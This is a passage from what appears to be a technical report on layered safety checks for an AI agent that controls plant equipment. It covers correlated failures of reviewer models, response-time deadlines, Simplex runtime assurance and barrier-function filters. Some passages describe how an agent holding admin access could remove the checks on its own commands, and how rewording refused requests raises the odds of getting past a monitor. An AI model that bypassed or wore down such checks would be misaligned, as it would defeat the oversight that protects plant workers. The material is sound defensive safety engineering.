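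The network is a shared cause of failure if the gateway reads the tank level over the same cables and switches that carry the agent's commands, because an intruder there could alter both the reading and the command. Koelemij (2026) notes in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that an AI may act logically on manipulated data and still make the process unsafe. A gateway that relied on the same data could approve the unsafe action even if its own logic were correct.

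One administrator account may be able to change the gateway's rules, the PLC's program and the settings that bypass alarms. If the agent runs under that account, or can obtain its password, a single bad decision could lead it to both issue a command and remove the checks on that command. Koelemij argues that an AI should not be able to alter shutdown logic or trip settings, or to bypass independent safeguards. Using separate equipment does not always prevent this kind of access. In 2017, attackers using the Triton malware reached a plant's safety controllers.

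Several checks can fail together if the same person wrote their rules. An engineer who misreads a drawing and thinks that the tank is safe up to 96 percent may write that limit into the prompt, the gateway and the PLC, and all three checks will then be wrong in the same way. The Process Safety Leadership Group notes that when people check each other's work, the check has no benefit if both rely on the same mistaken information. It also warns that a colleague sent to confirm that a valve is closed may do so without asking whether it is the right valve. A reviewing model that receives only the agent's summary of its planned action is in a similar position.

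Models can also fail in the same way, whether or not they come from the same family. If one language model proposes a command and another reviews it, the value of the review depends on how often both make the same mistake.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers met this problem before there were language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a majority vote among the programs decides each answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the classic test, which Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, without consulting one another. In a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.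 Most of the joint failures came from a few kinds of mistake, especially in certain geometric calculations.

Supporters of N-version programming, including its co-inventor Algirdas Avizienis, objected that the students had not followed the disciplined process the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested whether versions fail independently, not whether several versions are better than one. Hatton later argued that several versions can be well worth having even when their failures correlate.

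Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. In the million-case trial, at least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Changing the language or agent did not reliably help. Many programs made the same geometric error. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

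Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. About 32 percent of the groups still failed, and if each of those had failed about 419 times, the average across all groups would be close to 131. Voting seems to have removed the mistakes found in only one program but left the shared mistake almost untouched.

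Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks: 224 programming problems, 12 models and five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24 percent of the possible improvement. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. This suggests that telling the same model to act as a safety reviewer may not provide an independent second opinion.

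Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the permitted range. The study's overlap score, which is zero when failures are independent, rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. Part of this rise occurred because the score grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge cases, but that alone would raise it only to about 3. The result applies directly to safety limits, which are edge cases by nature.

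A single correct refusal in a chain of safety checks is enough to stop a harmful command, whereas in a vote among three programs, two wrong ones can outvote the right one. But any check in the chain can also block a harmless command.

### Language models that make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Plant operators who pick the two best models available might therefore get less independence than they expect.

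In tests where models marked other models' answers, each marker was too generous to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A model that reviews machine commands could fail in the same way, and its approval would look like confirmation.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier work, so the comparison is loose. Forecasting errors can also correlate simply because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

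Some pairs of models are more independent than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by measuring how well their answers to open-ended prompts compressed together, which indicates how much structure the texts share. Pairs that shared less structure also shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where zero is the level expected by chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning showed no such trend. Choosing a reviewer carefully could perhaps halve the excess of shared mistakes, but even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

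A second reviewer helps less when its misses are correlated with the first's. Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of hazardous commands. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent, of hazardous commands get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent, so the second model cuts the misses by about half instead of by a factor of 10. The 0.5 is an assumption. None of these studies had models judge commands to machines, so none provides a beta factor for the mixing tank.

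### When AI writes the controller's check

A PLC is less separate from the AI if a language model wrote the PLC's program, even though no language model runs inside it. *Spec2Control*, a 2025 paper by Koziolek and colleagues, describes a system that turns written plant requirements into graphical control logic. In tests on 10 descriptions of control tasks, the system generated 98.6 percent of the connections correctly and saved most of the engineers' labour. The work was intended for ABB's commercial engineering tools.

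An average of 98.6 percent does not show which connections were wrong. A misplaced connection to a display is a nuisance, but one in the logic that closes the inlet valve could remove the check.

The more serious concern is that the layers may share the same error. Suppose the requirement is "stop filling at 90 percent", and it is unclear whether that means 90 percent of the sensor's range or of the tank's volume. A model that picks the wrong meaning when it writes the PLC program may pick it again when it writes the gateway's rule or decides to open the valve. The PLC will run the faulty line exactly as written on every cycle. Disconnecting the AI would not fix this, because the error was in the PLC program before the plant started.

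Ordinary acceptance tests may not find such a fault. All 48 programs in the trial by Ron and colleagues had passed 200 tests, but 21 of them later failed in the larger trial. Tests written by the same model may also repeat its misreading. A plant can still use AI to draft controller code, but someone should separately derive the safety limits from the hazard analysis, and fill a real tank with water past the limit to see whether the valve shuts. If the model also wrote the safety system's logic, even the outcome in the last row of the worked example becomes possible.

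### The case against adding layers

Some critics object to the habit of adding protections. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices bring new parts and connections, which can interact in ways nobody foresaw. At the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. A gateway could cause a similar failure on a smaller scale. If it stops responding while the inlet valve is open, the operator's command to close the valve cannot get through.

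People may also change their behaviour when protection is added. In a 2004 article on the "problem of redundancy problem", the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether more guards make a nuclear site more secure. Each extra guard might be working with thieves. Guards may relax because they expect others to be watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel well protected. According to British fuel-storage guidance, workers may also relax when they know that a colleague will check what they do. An operator who trusts the gateway might approve the agent's requests without reading them, and the company might then give the agent more authority because no accident has happened.

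Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with Knight undermined one assumption of independence, also argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that treating an accident as a chain of failures leaves out accidents in which every component works as specified. In the example of the unrinsed tank, the level sensor, PLC and valve all work, but the tank still fills with the wrong mixture. Treating accidents this way also hides pressures that gradually weaken many layers. A cut in the maintenance budget could delay the float switch's test, the sensor's calibration and the gateway's updates, but the formula would still treat the layers as independent.

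Defenders of layered protection can grant much of this, because the objections apply to some layers more than others. Perrow's objection applies most strongly to complicated devices in the path of normal commands. A float switch adds only a contact and some wiring, and about the worst it can do to the tank is shut the valve unnecessarily. The results with coding agents suggest that even correlated versions can catch one another's rare mistakes, so imperfect independence is no reason to have only one check. Leveson's point is harder to answer from within LOPA, since a layer can guard only against a hazard that someone has identified, and so the plant needs a better analysis before anyone counts layers.

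As for complacency, the Process Safety Leadership Group requires anyone who claims credit for a check to explain in writing why the checker would succeed where the first person failed. At the mixing tank, that explanation would be easier to write for a second valve closed by the float switch than for another language model reading the same level.

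## How fast a check must act and what it costs

Every safety function has a deadline, and some checks are too slow to meet it. A second valve, for example, protects the tank only if it closes before the liquid reaches the rim.

### Deadlines in plants and cars

Process engineers call the deadline for a safety check to act the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

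Suppose the open inlet raises the tank's level by one percentage point every 20 seconds, and the float switch trips at 95 percent. If the agent opens the valve at 50 percent and never closes it, the tank overflows after 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The float switch cannot react until the liquid lifts it, which leaves only 100 seconds to stop the flow.

Marszal makes the same distinction in another Kenexis podcast, with the example of a reactor whose coolant pump fails. Minutes may pass before the reactor is hot enough to trip the safety function, and the heat must travel through the metal sleeve around the sensor. The safety function can't use any of that time to respond. In January 2025, the IEC 61511 committee was therefore planning to base its response-time requirement on a "maximum equipment response time", which starts only when the sensor reaches the trip point.

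Kenexis usually allows a safety function 10 seconds: one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. Sensors and logic typically take 100 to 300 milliseconds each, but a valve closes at about one inch per second, so a six-inch valve needs six seconds. If a model's two-second judgement replaced the logic at the mixing tank, it would take only 2 percent of the 100 seconds available. Speed does not rule out a language model here, but shared failures and the difficulty of auditing it count against relying on one.

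Equipment also slows with age. A common rule of thumb is that a safety function should respond within half the time available. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, finds this somewhat arbitrary. The rule leaves room for the response time to double, which would take ten years if the equipment slowed by 7 percent a year. A valve handling a sticky ingredient might slow that much, but a switch that cuts power to a pump motor would hardly slow. Dearden recommends measuring the response during routine tests and adjusting the margin to match the results.

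The car industry's counterpart is the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) follows ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic safety in cars, in defining it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard requires them to divide up the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

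Detection and reaction must both fit within the interval. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that a fault may occur just after a diagnostic test and go unnoticed until the next one. If tests run every 50 milliseconds and the reaction takes 100, the worst-case total is 150 milliseconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 4.5 metres in that time, and 60 metres during a two-second call to an AI model.

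### Stopping a machine before a person reaches it

Around a robot or a press, designers convert time into distance. The international standard ISO 13855 tells them how far from a hazard to place a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone passing through. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019) reproduces the 2010 edition, which gives this formula:

S = K × T + C

The minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard is S = K × T + C. K is the speed at which a person approaches, normally 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a hand reaching in at close range. T is the time from detection until the machine can no longer cause injury, including the reaction times of the sensor and controller and the machine's stopping time. C allows for how far a hand can get past the beams before they detect it. For a curtain that detects objects at least d millimetres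 wide, with d no more than 40, C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, or zero if that is negative. A curtain that detects objects at least 30 millimetres wide adds 128 millimetres to the distance.

If the sensor and safety controller react in 0.1 seconds and the machine stops in 0.3, the distance is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres plus C. If the stop instead waits 2 seconds for a model's judgement, the distance is 1.6 × 2.3 = 3.68 metres plus C. For a robot that can reach one metre in every direction, the area to keep clear grows from about 8 to 69 square metres, ignoring C. These distances do not protect someone who runs, because the standard leaves out running, jumping and falling.

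ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced the 2010 edition. In *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the safety equipment maker Pilz gives its formula as S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z, where S is the minimum distance between safeguard and hazard, K is a person's approach speed, T is the response time, D<sub>DS</sub> is the reaching distance and Z covers extras such as measurement error. *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), describes a robot cell with a response time of 0.3 seconds. The cell needs 0.97 metres of separation if its sensor detects objects 55 millimetres wide, but 1.45 metres if it detects only those of 70 millimetres or more, because the coarser sensor could miss an outstretched arm. The finer sensor therefore saves 0.48 metres, as much as cutting the response time by 0.3 seconds would.

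Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, need a longer formula because the robot may also be moving towards the person. The method is speed and separation monitoring. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that its distance formula is now in a mandatory annex of the 2025 robot safety standard. The required distance is the sum of:

- the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops
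- the distance the robot covers while reacting
- the distance the robot covers while braking
- the allowance C for a reaching hand
- allowances for errors in locating the person and the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small robot arm. The person approaches at 0.8 metres per second and the robot at 0.3. The robot reacts in 0.08 seconds and takes another 0.15 seconds to stop. The allowances add 0.12 metres. With steady braking, the required distance between the person and the robot is about 0.35 metres. A two-second reaction would raise it to 2.46 metres. The paper uses 0.8 metres per second to suit a small workspace. At normal walking speed, with the original reaction time, the required distance would be 0.53 metres.

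The robot can also slow down before it has to stop. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. As a person crosses the warning field toward the protective field, the robot's speed falls steadily from normal to zero. A language model could take several seconds to plan each of this robot's steps, as long as the robot can slow down and stop without waiting for the model.

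### Response times at each layer

A check's average response time can be misleading because some responses take longer. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera check that stops a robot when a person enters a danger zone. A language model helps write the safety rule beforehand, but only a small vision network and ordinary code run during operation. In tests covering 10,000 cycles, the check took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average, depending on the scene, and 53 to 58 milliseconds at worst.

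A check can take longer than the longest time observed. In one scene, no cycle took more than 58 milliseconds, but the longest times for the check's three stages add up to 76. Analog Devices notes that designers of safety networks must add up the maximum guaranteed times, and may use measurements only to see whether the total is plausible.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each stage takes when a light curtain stops a walking robot. The light curtain takes 11 milliseconds according to its data sheet, the safety PLC 15 to 40, and the wireless link 30 to 39. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1 second to come to a balanced stop. The paper puts the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but the link may take up to 192 milliseconds before a timer stops the robot. With that delay, the total is about 1.3 seconds. In the added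 time, a person could walk another 25 centimetres.

| Part of the path | Typical or measured time | Worst case to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Large model call | Seconds, in the browser agents that Jiang and colleagues tested | Unlimited unless the software sets a timeout |
| Small guard model | Depends on its size, hardware and length of input | The timeout |
| Rule engine in the agent software | Almost instant for a few comparisons; longer if it fetches a reading | The timeout, plus delays from other programs |
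| Network gateway | Its own processing plus any request for the tank level | The timeout, plus network delay |
| Safety PLC or similar logic | 15–40 ms (Ding and colleagues); typically 100–300 ms (Kenexis) | 1 s in Kenexis's usual specification |
| Wireless safety link | 30–39 ms (Ding and colleagues) | 192 ms in the same test cell |
| Safety relay | Manufacturer's data sheet | Manufacturer's stated maximum |
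| Shut-off valve | About 1 s per inch (Kenexis) | 8 s in Kenexis's usual specification; longer for large valves |

Guard models, rule engines and gateways have no general response time because so much depends on the installation. A plant has to measure the response times of its own checks under heavy load and set a timeout. For relays and light curtains, the designer usually starts from the response time the vendor gives.

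How much a delay matters also depends on the command. If a gateway takes two seconds to approve opening the inlet, the batch starts two seconds late, but the same delay in closing the inlet lets liquid keep flowing in. The gateway can therefore let "close inlet" through immediately and reserve slower checks for "open inlet". Letting close commands through immediately would be wrong for a cooling valve, where closing may be the dangerous action.

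### When the network fails

A timeout limits how long a check can delay a command, but someone still has to decide what happens when it expires. A check "fails open" if commands pass through while it isn't working, and "fails closed" if they are blocked. The terms describe the check, not the valve or other equipment being controlled, so a gateway that fails open could leave an inlet valve open or closed.

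If the AI model runs in the cloud, losing the connection stops its new commands but does not close a valve that is already open. The danger is greater when the agent runs at the plant and only its guard model is remote, because the agent can keep issuing commands. The orchestration software may treat a missing answer from the guard model as permission or refusal, depending on what its programmer chose.

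A gateway on the only route to the PLC blocks all commands when it loses power, so the operator needs another way to close the inlet, such as a wired push-button. Some network devices instead connect their two ports directly when power fails, which lets commands through unchecked. If the gateway is running but cannot read the tank's level, it should block commands to open the inlet but allow commands to close it.

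The PLC keeps running its program without the network. The agent's last request to open the valve remains in the PLC's memory, so filling continues until the PLC's own level limit stops it. An engineer can add a watchdog, a timer that puts the machine into its safe state when expected messages stop arriving. Ding and colleagues cut the link to their walking robot in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time, whereas cutting its power would have made it fall.

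The float switch does not use the network at all, and if the electricity fails, the valve's spring closes the inlet.

In *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an opinion article for the US National Society of Professional Engineers, Steve Yates argues that rules for autonomous machines should run locally, as PLC logic does. A connection with 99.9 percent uptime can still be down for 8 hours and 46 minutes a year.

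Restoring a lost connection can also be dangerous. In 2023, autonomous trucks at a coal mine in Queensland lost contact with their central systems, and an excavator operator left the cab during the outage. As the operator was walking back, the link returned and a truck reversed into the excavator. No one was injured. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, a person must acknowledge every stop before the robot can move again. The mixing tank needs a similar rule for old commands, because the tank may have filled while a request to open its inlet waited through an outage.

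### Buying, testing and running the checks

The cost of a safety check includes engineering and testing as well as equipment. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* reported in 2021 that collaborative robots cost from 50 percent to over 100 percent more than ordinary industrial robots, and favoured adding safety sensors to an ordinary robot instead. The comparison is old, and it covers whole robots rather than their safety parts. For safety PLCs, relays and gateways, a plant has to rely largely on vendors' quotations, and it must estimate its own engineering and testing costs.

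Much of the engineering work can be paperwork. IEC 61511 lists 29 items for a plant to specify about its safety functions. Marszal says that writing out all 29 for every function takes far too long and produces documents that go out of date. Kenexis instead writes shared requirements, such as the 10-second response, and records exceptions for equipment such as very large valves.

Each routine test of the float switch takes a technician's time and may interrupt production, but testing more often finds hidden faults sooner. A safety system that is out of action 1 percent of the time if tested yearly would be out about 0.5 percent of the time if tested every six months, but the plant would pay for twice as many tests.

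Software checks cost little per command, but the total depends on how often they run. Suppose, for illustration, that a model check costs one cent. Checking 200 commands a day would cost $2, but running the check ten times a second to monitor the tank would cost $8,640 a day. RoboGuard also has a running cost because it uses a language model to apply its rules to a scene. A comparison in a PLC costs almost nothing to repeat.

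False trips, in which a check stops a harmless action, can cost far more than running the check. At the rates that Taukoor and colleagues found for the two guard models, a plant issuing 200 harmless commands a day would get about 8 false trips with Llama-Guard 3 and 106 with Granite Guardian 3. If an operator needed five minutes to clear each one, clearing those from Granite Guardian 3 would take almost nine hours a day. Frequent stops also give people a motive to defeat the check.

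A slower check can still save money if it stops or slows the machine less often. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) compared camera systems with a laser scanner on a robot that tightens screws beside a worker. The best system, which could distinguish parts of the body, had high latency but still cut task time by more than 15 percent compared with the scanner, because the robot spent less time at reduced speed. The test involved one person and one task, and the system was not certified. Its distance calculation left out the robot's stopping distance because the aim was to slow the robot to a speed at which contact would not injure anyone.

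### Changing a rule

Suppose engineers decide to lower the tank's filling limit from 90 to 85 percent. The table gives a typical procedure for making this change at each layer, though a plant's own rules may require more.

| Layer | Change | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Edit the prompt; changing a trained refusal needs a retrained or different model | Repeat the full set of test commands, because new wording can affect unrelated answers |
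| Orchestration | Change a value in the code or settings | Run automated tests, then try the agent without live equipment |
| Gateway | An administrator changes the rule | Replay recorded commands and confirm that "close inlet" still passes |
| Controller | Load a changed program into the PLC | Test the limit on the real tank, often during a planned shutdown |
| Hardware interlock | Move the float and update the drawings | Fill the tank to the new level and time the valve |

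The prompt is the easiest to edit, but testing it gives the least certainty, because the model may pass every test and still disobey the new limit later. Moving the float takes more work, but one filling test can show directly whether the new position is right.

A check may also need re-validation even when its rule has not changed. A new pump that fills the tank twice as fast leaves the float switch 50 seconds to act instead of 100. If a heavier gripper makes a robot take 0.1 seconds longer to stop, its light curtain has to move back 16 centimetres. When a supplier updates a language model, the plant has to repeat the safety tests and the timing tests, even if the prompt is the same.

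## Letting an unverified controller act inside verified limits

A plant would have less to re-test after a model update if its safety case did not depend on the model. Runtime assurance can achieve this by pairing a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified monitor. The controller runs the machine, and the monitor overrides it before the machine reaches a state from which no command could prevent an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers then need not repeat the safety verification when the controller changes. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, includes a similar idea called the supervision function.

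### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, Simplex, began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. Factories have a similar need. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that turned down an improvement already proven on a pilot line. The technician who wrote the plant's PLC programs had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the process. Running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote does not help with such upgrades. If a minority of the computers get the new version, the others outvote it however good it is, and if a majority get it, one bug can bring down the system.

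Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller, which is the AI agent in the mixing tank example, chooses commands for performance and doesn't need to be verified. The baseline controller only has to keep the machine safe, so it can be simple enough to verify. For the tank, it closes the inlet and keeps it closed. The decision module reads the machine's state at regular intervals and switches control to the baseline controller when safety requires it.

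The safety check must intervene while the machine can still stay within its limits. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a can stop in time only if it is at least v²/2a from the wall. At 30 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is about 56 metres.

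Let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the baseline controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. At each reading, the decision module checks whether the machine could leave R before the module can next act. If it could, the baseline controller takes over immediately. A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it, whatever the advanced controller does.

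Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited the audience to add any bugs they liked to the running control software, and the bugs could not make the control worse than before. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a plasma deposition process used to make semiconductors.

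### How a slow monitor costs capacity

Suppose a stronger pump now raises the tank's level by 2 percentage points a second. The inlet valve takes 3 seconds to close, and liquid may flow at the full rate until it has closed. The monitor reads the level once a second. In the worst case, the level passes the monitor's threshold just after a reading, so a second goes by before the monitor orders closure, and the valve needs 3 more. The level rises 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 points in that time, so the monitor must order closure at 92 percent. In general:

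threshold = 100 − rate of rise × (time between readings + closing time)

If the monitor reads the level only every 5 seconds, the threshold falls to 100 − 2 × 8 = 84 percent.

The slower monitor reduces how much of the tank the agent can use. To make batches of a predictable size, the agent has to order the valve closed before the monitor does. With readings every second, it can order closure just below 92 percent, and the level ends just below 98. With readings every 5 seconds, it must order closure just below 84 percent, and the level ends just below 90. If it waits longer, the monitor may close the valve at any moment, and the final level could be anywhere from 90 to 100 percent. In a 10,000-litre tank, the slower monitor makes every full batch 800 litres smaller.

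| Monitor | Closure threshold | Fullest predictable batch |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every 0.1 s | 93.8% | 99.8% |
| Reads every 1 s | 92% | 98% |
| Reads every 5 s | 84% | 90% |
| Reads every 5 s, then takes 2 s to decide | 80% | 86% |

An electrician also has to lower the float switch from 95 percent to 94 percent or less, because it now leaves 2.5 seconds for a valve that takes 3.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the flow as well as the level. If the pump slows to 0.5 points a second near the top, the threshold for five-second readings rises to 96 percent, as long as the agent cannot speed the pump up again between readings.

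### What the guarantee assumes

The 92 percent threshold is reliable only if the numbers used to calculate it are accurate. If the level sensor reads 3 points low, the monitor may not order closure until the true level reaches 97 percent, and the tank can overflow.

The model of the machine must also stay valid. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If wear slows the inlet valve from 3 seconds to 5, the same threshold lets the level reach 92 + 2 × (1 + 5) = 104 percent, which is an overflow.

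The time a monitor takes to respond must have an upper bound, because otherwise no threshold would be safe while the tank's valve was open. In the three-computer version by Sha and colleagues, once a leader's fault becomes detectable, the other computers remove that leader within twice the longest sampling period. With one-second sampling, that limit is 2 seconds, and the tank's threshold would be 90 percent.

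The fallback has to work in time. A proof that "close the inlet" is the right command doesn't help if the valve is jammed. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods of designing backup controllers for setting no real-time deadline for the correction. The agent must also have no way to operate the valve that bypasses the verified limits.

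The designer must also decide when the agent gets control back. Suppose the process slowly draws liquid from the tank while the level is near 92 percent. If the monitor returned control as soon as the level fell below the threshold, the valve would open and shut repeatedly. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out actuators. One remedy is hysteresis, where the monitor closes the inlet at 92 percent but returns control only at, say, 88. Another is to latch the fallback until an operator has looked at the problem.

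### Checking an escape plan before each command

An engineer can work out a tank's recoverable states on paper, but for a machine with many moving parts, it may be easier to simulate the recovery from its current state. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) builds on this idea with Black-Box Simplex. Ordinary Simplex needs no knowledge of the advanced controller's internals, but its baseline controller must be verified in advance. Black-Box Simplex also removes that requirement, because its decision module checks every fallback plan before relying on it.

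Suppose the agent asks to keep the inlet open for one more second. A backup planner, which may itself be a neural network, proposes closing the valve afterwards and leaving it closed. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. It accepts the agent's command only if the level stays within its limit throughout and the tank ends in a state where it can safely remain. It then stores the rest of the plan.

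At 91 percent, the sequence leads to 91 + 2 + 6 = 99 percent, so the module accepts the command. A second later the level is 93 percent, and the same command would lead to 93 + 2 + 6 = 101 percent. The module rejects it and carries out the stored plan, which closes the valve and leaves the tank at 99 percent. If the planner produces a bad plan, the machine uses the last good one, so a poor planner can reduce performance without making the machine unsafe.

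The simulation needs an accurate model of the machine and has to finish before the next command is due. Checks in the paper's experiments took about 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, but a small embedded computer may be too slow to simulate a complex machine in time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), engineers do the heavy analysis at design time, and the machine combines the results with current information to construct its safe region as it runs. The design also allows several fallback controllers, each able to recover from states that another cannot. In three path-following runs, the design kept sideways deviation below the 1-metre limit.

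### Altering a command instead of rejecting it

The valve is either open or closed, but a variable-speed pump can fill the tank at any rate up to its maximum, so the monitor can reduce a dangerous command just enough to make it safe. Control barrier functions are a way to calculate the reduction.

The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Every command must satisfy

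dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the AI requested.

For the tank, let L be the level in percent and u the inflow in points per second, so dL/dt = u. Take h = 100 − L. Then dh/dt = −u, and the inequality becomes

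u ≤ α(100 − L)

With α = 0.1 per second, a request for 2 percentage points per second passes unchanged until the level reaches 80 percent. The filter reduces it to 1 at 90 percent and to 0.5 at 95 percent. The level approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

This example assumes continuous readings and a flow that changes instantly. If the filter holds each command for T seconds, the level can exceed 100 percent when αT is greater than 1, so with α = 0.1, readings must be no more than 10 seconds apart. If the pump takes time to slow down, h must also account for the liquid that enters during that time.

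The filter avoids chatter because its corrections grow gradually, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it generally needs more computing power than a switch. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* describes a harder problem, which is that sometimes no available command satisfies the inequality. Suppose a second pipe, which the agent does not control, adds 0.5 points a second. At 98 percent, the rule requires u + 0.5 ≤ 0.2, so the inlet pump would have to run backwards. Choosing h is also difficult for complicated machines. Adhikary and Dey describe the search for a barrier function as NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

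Even if the filter makes the smallest numerical change that keeps a command within limits, it may still spoil the batch. If a recipe needs two ingredients to enter at equal rates, halving one rate gives the wrong mixture. The filter should at least report its changes to the agent, or the agent will plan its next step as if the ingredients had entered at the rates it commanded.

### What changes when the controller is a language model

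Even a fairly accurate check becomes less reliable when a language model can reword refused requests and try again. If a check wrongly accepts 5 percent of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 percent after 10 independent tries and 92 percent after 50, according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

Their remedy is to have the monitor work out the whole set of permitted commands from its own information, without using anything the agent tells it. For the tank, the set might be "any inflow up to 1 point a second". The agent gains nothing by trying again, because its wording cannot enlarge the set. Over a run of T decisions, Wan and colleagues prove that

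chance of a violation ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ<sub>T</sub> + η

Each ᾱ is an upper bound on the chance that the set at that step contains an unsafe command, and η is the risk left over from the fallback's design. The result holds for any AI, even if someone replaces the model during the run.

The sum can grow quickly. At one decision a second, an eight-hour shift has 28,800 decisions, so even a one-in-a-million chance of error in each would give a bound of 2.9 percent per shift, plus η. A fixed rule such as u ≤ α(100 − L) adds no random error, so the remaining statistical risk is in the estimate of the level.

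Wan and colleagues also show how poor observation of the state limits a monitor's accuracy. Suppose two states require different decisions. Let ᾱ be the chance of permitting something unsafe, β the chance of failing to permit what the task needs, and δ how well the monitor can distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Then ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1. If a stuck sensor gives the same reading for a half-full tank and a nearly full one, δ is 0. A monitor that keeps ᾱ to 1 percent must then refuse at least 99 percent of legitimate requests to fill the tank. Taukoor and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for checks that read only a command's wording.

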